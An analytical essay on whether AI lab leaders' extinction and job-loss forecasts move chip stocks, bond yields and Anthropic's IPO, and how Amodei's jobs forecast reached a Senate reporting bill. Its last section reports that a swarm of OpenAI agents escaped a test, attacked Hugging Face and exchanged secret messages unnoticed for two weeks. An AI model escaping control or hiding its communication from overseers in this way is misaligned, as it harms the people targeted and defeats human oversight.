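These episodes are a poor sample for estimating how much lab leaders' statements usually matter. Journalists look for an explanation when prices fall, and an alarming remark from a famous executive is easy to find. They rarely write about the many days when Musk makes a striking prediction and chip shares barely move. A fair study would need to list the statements before looking at prices, record exactly when each became public, and separate probabilities from calls to slow down and from spending announcements.

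Such a study would also need many statements. If chip shares' abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2.5% a day, the average over *n* separate days has a standard error of 2.5% / √*n*. Researchers would then need about 49 statements to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 1% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 0.5% effect would take nearly 200, each on a day without other important AI news. Adding more companies wouldn't help much, because chipmakers' shares tend to rise and fall together.

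## Do long-term prices suggest that investors believe the numbers?

Share prices can fall for many reasons on any given day, but interest rates on long-term government bonds depend partly on how people expect to be living ten or thirty years from now. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that these rates are therefore a good way to check whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) should be high if investors expect either explosive growth or human extinction, but they were not high in 2023.

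### Why boom and doom should both raise rates

People save so they can spend more later. Someone who expects to be five times richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead by then has no reason to. People with either expectation would save less and try to borrow more, which would push up interest rates.

Economists call the standard formula for this the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written out separately, it is:

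real interest rate = impatience + yearly hazard of extinction + risk aversion × expected growth

Impatience is how strongly people prefer a pleasure this year to the same pleasure next year, even if they are sure to be alive for both. The hazard is the yearly chance of extinction. Growth is the yearly increase in consumption per person. Risk aversion is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If it is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of another dollar, and if it is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter.

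In one example, Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1% and risk aversion at 1. Growth of 1% a year then implies a real rate of 2%, which they called "not far off" the level in advanced economies at the time. Growth of 30% a year, their threshold for transformative AI that goes well, implies a real rate of 31%.

They also checked whether rates move with growth in practice. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so they didn't have to guess how much inflation investors expected. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. But reliable data on these bonds go back only a few decades, and growth never came near 30% in that time.

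### What a p(doom) would add if investors believed it

The hazard term can convert a p(doom) into an interest rate. The table assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the catastrophe kills everyone.

| Chance of extinction | Spread over | Yearly hazard, in % (and percentage points added to the real rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 years | 0.35 |
| 25% | 30 years | 1.0 |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.1 |
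| 25% | 10 years | 2.9 |

A bond that will pay $100 in ten years, adjusted for inflation, costs $82 today at a real rate of 2%. An investor who sees a 25% chance that nobody will be alive to collect the money should pay only three-quarters of that, or $61.50, which would raise the yield to almost 5% a year. Both periods in the table are assumptions, because Amodei gave no deadline for his 25%. Christiano gave his "maybe 20 percent" a deadline of one year. If he had meant that everyone would die, and lenders had believed him, they would have wanted a repayment about 25% larger on a one-year loan, because they would have had only a four-in-five chance of being alive to collect it.

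Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 1% to 2.5% between 2023 and 2025. Under the assumptions about impatience and economic growth in Chow and colleagues' example, they would have yielded near 5% if investors had believed there was a 25% chance of extinction within ten years. The typical bond investor evidently did not believe this.

The comparison is less clear over thirty years. Ordinary 30-year US bonds yielded 5.38% in mid-September 2026. If investors expected inflation of 2.5% a year, the real yield was about 2.9%, close to the 3% that the formula gives for a 25% chance of extinction spread over thirty years. But investors may also have wanted extra interest because of government debt or uncertain inflation, and the formula isn't accurate enough to tell these reasons apart. Real yields were below zero in 2020 and 2021, and the formula can't give a negative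 yield for any risk of extinction if impatience and growth are 1% each.

Changes in rates are therefore more informative than their level. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, roughly as much as it would rise if investors fully believed there was a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. But most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022. The natural rate also fell on the days around major AI releases, so something else must have pushed it up.

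Bond yields are a poor measure of small probabilities. Each percentage point that investors add to their estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years raises the ten-year yield by only about 0.1 points. If the average investor put the chance at 2% rather than zero, the yield would be about 0.2 points higher, and nobody could separate that difference from everything else that affects bonds.

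### How the argument could fail

In the forum post where they first made the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years are low either because transformative AI is unlikely within that time or because the market is badly wrong about how soon it will come. Markets usually correct mistakes because people who spot them can make money. But an investor who expects extinction and bets that interest rates will rise makes money only if other investors come to share the fear early enough for the winnings to be spent. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates, on the Mercatus Center podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

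Uncertainty can also keep interest rates low even when investors expect rapid growth. People who expect to be richer on average, but fear they might end up poorer, save as a precaution, which lowers rates. Under common assumptions, the formula then subtracts half the square of risk aversion times the variance of growth. With risk aversion of 2, one extra point of expected growth raises the real rate by two points, while a standard deviation of 10% in growth lowers it by the same amount.

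Wachter and Wachter estimated in 2026 that technology companies' spending on AI implied expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk around it. If growth would otherwise have been 2%, real rates should rise by five percentage points under the simple formula with risk aversion of 1. In their model, which accounts for the risk, real rates rise by about half a point. Low real rates are therefore weak evidence against the lab leaders' economic forecasts.

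The effect of AI expectations on interest rates also depends on who receives the income from AI. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that AI will transfer workers' income to whoever controls the AI systems, and that richer households will control more of them. In that model, one-year interest rates reach 10–16% before transformative AI arrives. Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model with the opposite result, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

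Chow and colleagues mention two more exceptions. If people care only about being richer than their neighbours, growth that raises everyone's income equally gives them no reason to save less. If AI keeps creating appealing new products, an extra dollar may be worth just as much to people after they become far richer. Neither exception applies to the risk of extinction, which raises real rates in every model they consider.

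But a catastrophe that leaves survivors can lower interest rates. If AI ruined the economy and governments still paid their debts, government bonds would be worth most when their owners were desperate for money. Investors who feared that would pay more for bonds now, so yields would fall. Amodei's "really, really badly" could cover either kind of catastrophe, so an investor who fully believed the 25% still couldn't tell from it whether interest rates should rise or fall.

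### What bonds did when labs released new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US bond yields changed around the release of new models. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Investors learn something from a release about how fast AI is improving. Government bonds don't pay out of AI companies' profits, so if their yields move, investors presumably expect AI to affect the wider economy.

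Yields fell around the release of new AI models, although the simple argument implies that good news about AI progress should raise them. The average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. The fall usually began ten to fifteen trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that news had leaked, and outsiders did have early access to some models. For example, METR, which tests AI systems, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

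To see whether chance could explain the pattern, they ran a permutation test. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates in each calendar year as there were real releases, and measured how yields changed around them. If hardly any of these sets show a change as extreme as the one around the real releases, chance is a poor explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi found that, with windows of 15 trading days on each side of a release, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the many kinds of bond they had tested. With windows of 30 days the figure was 13%, above the usual 5% threshold. They also ran a test that allows for labs timing their releases in response to each other, by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the bond data backwards and forwards in time. That test gave 8% for the 15-day windows.

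The results are clearer when the releases are grouped by how forecasts moved around them. Metaculus, a website, collects public forecasts of when the first general AI system will be announced. To qualify, a system must, among other things, pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, and have general robotic abilities. The typical forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell around the 17, and in the 15-day windows chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. Yields showed no statistically significant change around the other 13.

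The result does not depend on any single release, and it held after controlling for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. But the windows overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, while the whole period contains only about 800. The average day therefore falls in more than two windows, which leaves few days outside the windows for comparison.

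Christensen and Rudebusch avoid much of this problem by counting only three days around each release. Their four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over those days. Ten-year inflation-protected yields fell by an average of 0.0129 percentage points a day over the same 75 trading days, or almost a full point in total. These results make it less likely that unrelated news during the longer windows caused the fall, but they aren't fully independent confirmation because Christensen and Rudebusch used nearly the same list of releases.

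### Why would good news for AI lower yields?

Under the simple formula, falling yields mean that investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance that money will stop mattering, which would happen if everyone were dead or had everything they wanted. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall, the average release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or the yearly chance of one of these extreme outcomes by 0.098 points.

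Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points, about equal to the hazard implied by a 25% chance of extinction within ten years. Since a probability can't fall below zero, investors must have started with at least that much fear or hope in late 2022, unless it built up again between releases. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the sizes surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

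Beliefs about extreme outcomes can't fully explain the changes in bond prices. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day are equally worthless if nobody is alive on that day, so news about extinction should change both prices in the same proportion. But around the releases, longer-maturity ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation in the long run.

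Economists have proposed several other explanations. In Maresca's 2026 model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer, so they save more. In Ricardo Caballero's more optimistic version, AI makes rich households richer, and because they save a larger share of what they have, the extra savings push interest rates down. Both explanations would be more convincing if share prices had jumped around the releases, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved as they did around random dates.

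Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron think faster growth would bring in more tax, making US government debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have dropped around the good-news releases, but it showed no strong pattern. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh has argued that AI will hold inflation down by making production cheaper. Christensen and Rudebusch suggest that investors may have come to expect lower real rates as a result, but they found no support for this in professional forecasters' inflation expectations.

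Yields also reacted oddly, falling on good news but not rising on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi argue that the bad news wasn't really bad. Even around the 13 releases that moved the main forecast later, Metaculus forecasters became an average of 0.5 points more confident that AI would match human intelligence before 2040. Around the other 17, they became 1.3 points more confident.

None of these explanations easily accounts for the findings in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026). The paper adds open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to an earlier version of the list, giving 24 closed models and 23 open ones. Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13–0.18 points around closed releases and rose by 0.11–0.15 points around open ones. For all 47 together, the change was roughly zero.

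If AI progress alone lowered yields, open releases should lower them too, since the underlying technology is similar and AGI forecasts moved in much the same way around open and closed releases. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many more companies to borrow and invest, which would push rates up, or that investors expect the benefits to spread more widely. The difference could also be a coincidence of timing. In some of his tests, the rise in yields around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend, although the gap between open and closed models was more robust. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved AGI forecasts earlier and those that moved them later, the distinction that mattered most in Andrews and Farboodi's results.

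### Releases are not statements

All three studies measure how the market reacts to products. None tested what happens to bonds when a lab leader gives a p(doom) or a date for AGI. Investors can try a new model and see what it does, but a p(doom) is only someone's forecast. If yields do respond to releases, that suggests investors take AI seriously, but it doesn't show whether they take lab leaders seriously.

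The effect of a single statement would probably be too small to detect. Suppose Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade had persuaded the average investor to raise their own estimate from 2% to 3%. That would be an unusually large effect for a social media post, but it would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the ten-year yield. Andrews and Farboodi needed 30 releases to detect a change of about that size.

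### Anthropic's first day on the stock market

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 looks like a more direct test, because investors could price a company whose own prospectus mentioned existential risks to humanity. They were eager to buy. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. That broke the IPO record of $75 billion, which SpaceX had set in June, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

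| 18–19 November 2026 | Price per share | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | |
| First trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| Day's high | $114.99 | +39% |
| Close | $97.17 | +17% |

The shares lost most of their early gain within about half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and anyone who bought at the first trade was down 13% by the close. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that US indices reached seven-month lows.

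Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reports that the company was worth $1.3 trillion at the close. Inquisitr gives a higher value, about $1.5 trillion, even though it uses the lower offer price, because its figure is "fully diluted", which means it counts shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees. On that basis, the closing price implies about $1.8 trillion.

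The 17% first-day gain on 19 November mainly shows how far below the market's price the company and its banks had set the offer. It does not show how investors judged the warnings, because they had been able to read them since October.

Even a steady price over many months would be almost no evidence of whether investors believe the extinction estimates. A given chance of extinction lowers the value of Anthropic's later profits and a supermarket chain's in the same proportion, so it gives an investor no reason to prefer the supermarket. It does give people a reason to spend money now instead of investing it, and if enough of them did so, interest rates would rise.

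Higher interest rates would in turn affect share prices, but not in a predictable direction. Chow and colleagues point out that rapid growth would increase companies' future profits while making investors value a future dollar less. If a company's profits grow in line with the economy and risk aversion is 1, the two effects cancel out. If risk aversion is 2, the higher interest rate outweighs the higher profits, so news of faster growth would make the shares fall.

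Fear of extinction could lower Anthropic's share price relative to the supermarket's if the danger comes from the same technology as the profits. Suppose superintelligence has an even chance of arriving, and an Anthropic share is worth $300 if it does and $50 if it doesn't. Ignoring interest, an investor who thinks superintelligence would be safe will pay $175. An investor who thinks it would have a 50% chance of killing everyone cares only about the futures in which people survive. Superintelligence has a one-third chance of having arrived in those futures, so this investor will pay about $133. But an investor who considers superintelligence perfectly safe and only one-third likely to arrive will pay the same amount, so the price alone isn't enough to tell whether investors fear superintelligence or doubt that it will arrive.

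## How did a forecast of job losses reach Congress?

The effect of Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs is easier to trace in the US Senate than the effect of any p(doom) is in the bond market. Within six months of his May 2025 interview with Axios, two senators had cited the forecast as a reason for a bill. One of them left out Amodei's name, half of the claim and the earliest date when describing it to the public. The bill would only require employers to count the jobs they lose or gain because of AI.

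### What each retelling changed

Amodei forecast that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%, both within one to five years. Axios paraphrased both claims, so the "could" may be the reporters' word. In the closest direct quotation, he describes a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". Amodei said he wanted to jolt the government and other AI companies into preparing, and that "the first step is warn".

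*The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (Senate HELP Committee minority staff, 2025) repeated the forecast in October 2025. The minority staff of the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) work for Bernie Sanders. They named Amodei, kept the word "could" and cited Axios in a footnote. They made one small change by writing "spiking unemployment to 10 to 20%", which presented the job losses as the cause of the rise in unemployment.

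The staff's much larger headline figure, a loss of nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years, came from ChatGPT rather than Amodei. They asked it to go through the federal government's descriptions of every occupation and predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. Most of the jobs at the top of the resulting list are in fast food, shops and warehouses, while Amodei had been talking about office jobs. The staff admitted that "no one knows exactly what will happen".

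A month later Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, announced their bill. In the press release, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2025), Hawley said "experts project" that AI could push unemployment as high as 10–20% within five years. That range is Amodei's, though Hawley may also have had other people in mind, and readers would probably have assumed that "experts" meant economists. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* reports that the senators cited Amodei's warning and other forecasts as reasons for the bill.

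Hawley also said that AI "is already replacing American workers". But two months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei agreed with some people that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. He complained that they had missed the time range in his forecast and thought he was describing the present.

The wording kept changing in 2026. Amodei's essay described AI "disrupting" half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but Kahn (2026), in *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast*, reported that it would eliminate them. In March the Washington radio station WTOP reported that Amodei had suggested AI could take over half of all jobs.

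| When | Source | Jobs | Unemployment | Time | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Axios | half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | could reach 10–20% | 1–5 years | Amodei |
| Oct 2025 | Senate HELP Committee minority staff | the same | 10–20%, as a result | 1–5 years | Amodei |
| Nov 2025 | Hawley, in the press release | not mentioned | could reach 10–20% | next 5 years | "experts" |
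| Jan 2026 | Amodei | half of entry-level white-collar jobs disrupted | no figure | 1–5 years | himself |
| Jan 2026 | Kahn | the same half eliminated | no figure | 1–5 years | Amodei |
| Mar 2026 | WTOP | half of all jobs could go | no figure | none | Amodei |

### What the bill would make employers report

The bill, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would collect data on AI's effects on jobs and contains no forecast. Listed companies and federal agencies would have 30 days after each quarter to tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off, hired or started retraining substantially because of AI, and how many vacated positions they had decided not to fill because of it. The department would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end, so a layoff in early January would be included in figures published by the end of May. The department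 would have 180 days from enactment to write rules on which private companies must report.

Collecting data is a sensible response to a forecast that has no stated probability. Suppose that preparing for mass unemployment would cost $100 billion and would save $400 billion if mass unemployment occurred. A Congress that had to decide immediately should prepare only if it thought the chance was above 25%, and Amodei's word "could" doesn't show whether he thought it was that high. But if good data would show in time whether the losses were coming, Congress could wait and spend the money only if necessary. Being able to wait is worth $30 billion on average if the chance of mass unemployment is 10%, and $50 billion if it is 50%. Senators who disagree widely about the forecast can therefore agree to pay for the data.

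That argument depends on accurate data, but the data might not be accurate, because each employer would decide for itself which layoffs were "substantially due" to AI, and the bill sets no penalty for getting it wrong. *New college grad unemployment will spike to 35% in 2 years* (Munis, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Altman accused companies of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for ordinary layoffs. Other companies might prefer to hide AI's role. In an economic policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) supports compulsory reporting, including by Anthropic itself, but recommends measuring things that are directly observable, such as how intensively a company uses AI.

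The figures also couldn't show whether Amodei's forecast was right. Employers would report their industry but not the occupation, age or seniority of the people affected, so nobody could tell how many of the lost jobs were entry-level office jobs. A vacancy would count only if someone had held the position in the previous quarter, so the figures would miss graduate jobs that companies never create. The Labor Department could fix much of this, because the bill lets it ask for any other relevant information.

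The Senate sent the bill to the HELP Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and PolicySoup's *S. 3108 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there at the start of September 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In April 2026 Warner and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced a weaker alternative, the *Workforce Transparency Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would let AI developers and their business customers choose whether to share data. The summary, *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026), describes AI as "primarily changing the nature of jobs rather than directly eliminating jobs", nearly the opposite of what Hawley had said in November. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, applauded the bill in a press release (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026).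 A voluntary scheme is less useful as an early warning, because the companies replacing the most people have the least reason to join it. A House draft of the same date (Rep. Horsford's office, 2026) keeps the compulsory version's list of what employers must report.

### Did Amodei stop saying it?

Warner told WTOP in March 2026 that Amodei had "stopped saying that". He believed AI leaders were deliberately toning down their predictions, and said other chief executives had privately admitted doing so for fear of a backlash.

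Warner was wrong about the jobs half of the forecast. Amodei had repeated it at Davos in January and in his essay, where he called it "my prediction". Warner would have had a better case on unemployment, because Amodei doesn't repeat the 10–20% figure in the essay's discussion of jobs.

The essay is unclear about how firmly Amodei held the view. In the introduction, he wrote that nothing in it was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". Later he wrote that he would "bet pretty strongly against" workers adapting to AI roughly as they had to earlier technologies, which suggests he thought such adaptation unlikely.

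In May 2026 Dario Amodei sounded more optimistic about jobs, though he still said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption". At an Anthropic event with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, he invoked the Jevons paradox, in which people may buy so much more of something when it becomes cheaper to produce that total use of the inputs rises. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presented this as a new narrative, but Amodei had used the same arithmetic in January to describe a stage in farming that ended when machines could do nearly everything.

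By June Amodei had become vaguer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote of "a decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and enduring job loss, but his discussion of jobs left out the 50% and 10–20% figures. In its framework that month, Anthropic accepted that some displacement might be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much". Warner's remark was roughly right by then, though it had been wrong when he made it three months earlier.

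Warner's own forecast went further than any of Amodei's. At a conference in March, he said unemployment among new graduates was 5.6% and offered to bet anyone in the audience that it would reach 30–35% within two years. On WTOP that month, however, he gave the current rate as roughly 9%, so the outcome of the bet could depend on which statistic is used.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Few of the executives Kahn met at Davos agreed with Amodei. Ravi Kumar, who runs the technology services company Cognizant, was hiring more graduates than ever because they learn AI tools quickly. Raj Sharma of the accounting firm EY said AI had made it profitable to do tax work for mid-sized companies, a $6 billion market, without firing anyone. Salesforce had filled half its vacancies from its own staff in 2025, up from 19% in the past. This helps its current employees, but the share of vacancies going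 to outsiders, including new graduates, fell from 81% to 50%.

Finance chiefs also expected small losses. In a survey that Munis cites, they predicted the loss of about 502,000 roles in 2026, or 0.4% of roughly 125 million. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers had blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in 2026 by the end of November, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025. That is 21% of all the cuts counted, but about 0.1% of the 125 million roles. AI-washing, or blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons, would make the AI count too high, and unannounced decisions not to hire would make it too low.

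The evidence most awkward for Amodei comes from his own company. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises a July essay by Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics. US unemployment was 4.2% in June. It had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers, and McCrory didn't expect AI to raise it noticeably over the following year.

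McCrory did find that companies had become slower to hire young workers in the most exposed occupations, the workers Amodei was worried about. This can happen without much effect on unemployment, because the official rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst but is working in a café counts as employed. AI may not be the main cause of the slower hiring. Warner pointed out that some companies hired too many people after the pandemic and are now shrinking.

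### What would count as coming true by May 2030?

Axios published the interview on 28 May 2025, so the five years end in late May 2030. Hawley's "next five years" would extend the deadline to November 2030, and Amodei's restatement in his essay could extend it to January 2031. Holding Amodei to the original date seems fairest.

A reasonable criterion for the unemployment half of the forecast is an official US rate averaging at least 10% over any three consecutive months before the deadline. Anthropic's framework also uses about 10% as its threshold for "recession-level disruption". The pandemic pushed unemployment above 10% in 2020, so the criterion should also require unemployment to rise more in the occupations most exposed to AI than in others, a comparison McCrory already makes.

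To test the jobs half of the forecast, someone would have to choose a list of white-collar occupations now and count the people under 25 working in them. The forecast would be correct if that number, adjusted for the size of the age group, had fallen by half since May 2025. Disruption alone shouldn't count, because a junior lawyer whose work is disrupted by using AI all day is still employed.

Either part of the forecast could easily come true without the other. For unemployment to rise from 4.2% to 20%, another 15.8% of the labour force would have to be out of work. If all of those people had lost entry-level white-collar jobs, and half of such jobs had gone, those jobs must originally have employed nearly a third of the labour force. For unemployment to reach 10%, they would need to have employed only about 12%. The HELP staff's version, in which the loss of these jobs causes the rise in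 unemployment, is therefore plausible only near the bottom of the 10% to 20% range, unless more senior or manual workers also lose their jobs.

The lack of large job losses so far should lower people's estimates only slightly. Suppose someone gave the forecast a 40% chance in May 2025 and thought that, if it came true, it was equally likely to do so at any time between one and five years later. By December 2026 only about an eighth of that period had passed, so their estimate should have fallen to about 37%. Someone who expected gradual losses should have lowered their estimate by more, because if half of all entry-level office jobs were gradually disappearing, the early losses would show up in the data.

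### How much did the interview add?

The senators' own account is the best evidence that the interview mattered, but they had other reasons to worry. Axios' original article listed layoffs of 6,000 people at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, which mentioned AI. The HELP staff quoted Amazon telling employees that it expected AI to shrink its corporate workforce. When Warner explained his concern to WTOP, he talked about what Claude had done to the software and human resources industries, which was an effect of the product rather than of Amodei's statements about it.

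Congress stayed interested after Warner decided that Amodei had gone quiet. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes another bipartisan push for better statistics in July. In October, Senator Ron Wyden proposed a bill that would extend unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 52 if unemployment rose sharply, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. As with the reporting bill, lawmakers can support it without agreeing on how likely mass unemployment is.

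Hawley and Warner would therefore probably have introduced a similar bill without the interview, though perhaps later and with a less memorable number in the press release. The bill also contains no tax, which was the more expensive part of Amodei's advice. He had suggested to Axios a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue each time someone used a model.

Warner told WTOP that executives are much gloomier about jobs in private than in public. Axios' reporters had heard similar fears from other AI leaders who wouldn't go on the record. If many senators were hearing the same thing, Amodei's interview may have mattered mostly because they could quote him.

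## What have extinction probabilities changed in politics?

Senators quoted Amodei's job forecast to argue for a bill, but politicians have seldom used extinction probabilities this way. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade reached a very large audience, and politicians in the United States and Britain reacted within days. Most of them talked about AI systems that had already escaped control, or about insiders who admitted to being afraid, and hardly any mentioned a percentage.

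### The 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known early warning signed by lab leaders. The one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but contained no probability. Hundreds of people signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kestin and Soares, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

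Leaving out the number made the sentence easier to agree with, because people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. When YouGov put the same sentence to 1,001 US voters that July, 70% agreed.

Eight days after the statement appeared, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that the UK would host a summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, the US, China and other governments signed a declaration that mentioned "catastrophic" harm. The statement probably made the summit easier to justify, but Sunak had already discussed existential threats with the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement came out.

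### From Coxon's resignation to Amodei's essay

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and posted seven messages on X. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave a timeframe but no probability, and was describing what other people believe.

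Coxon also told The Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of 2027. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) describes this claim as more testable, but it is only slightly so, since almost no outcome would disprove a claim about what "could" happen in the most aggressive scenarios.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. That makes it hard to believe he was trying to promote the company's share sale.

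Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", in a post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger leads a research team but is not an executive, and he was giving his own opinion.

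Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. If he is right, some executives may privately hold higher estimates than Hubinger's, but Marks gave no figures.

Hubinger also said the risk from current models was low, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build ever more capable successors. Most headlines left this out, according to State of AI, so many readers may have thought he meant the chatbots they were already using.

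On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He didn't base his argument on an estimate of the chance of extinction, but wrote that two developments had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

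Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

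Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Chip shares fell sharply the next trading day.

Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But the blogger paddo pointed out that Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei having so much influence over the pace when his own company was winning the race. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% could hold any of these three positions.

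### What politicians pointed to

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Hubinger posted his estimate, so the estimate can't have prompted the proposal. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, argued for the ban mostly by citing incidents. It said that over 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had found their own way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to notice. It also said that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and accused them of doing nothing meaningful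 to keep their word.

Sanders treated lab leaders' statements about the danger as an admission, saying that they "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology". The announcement contained no probability of extinction. A politician can quote an admission or a broken promise without having to defend a figure.

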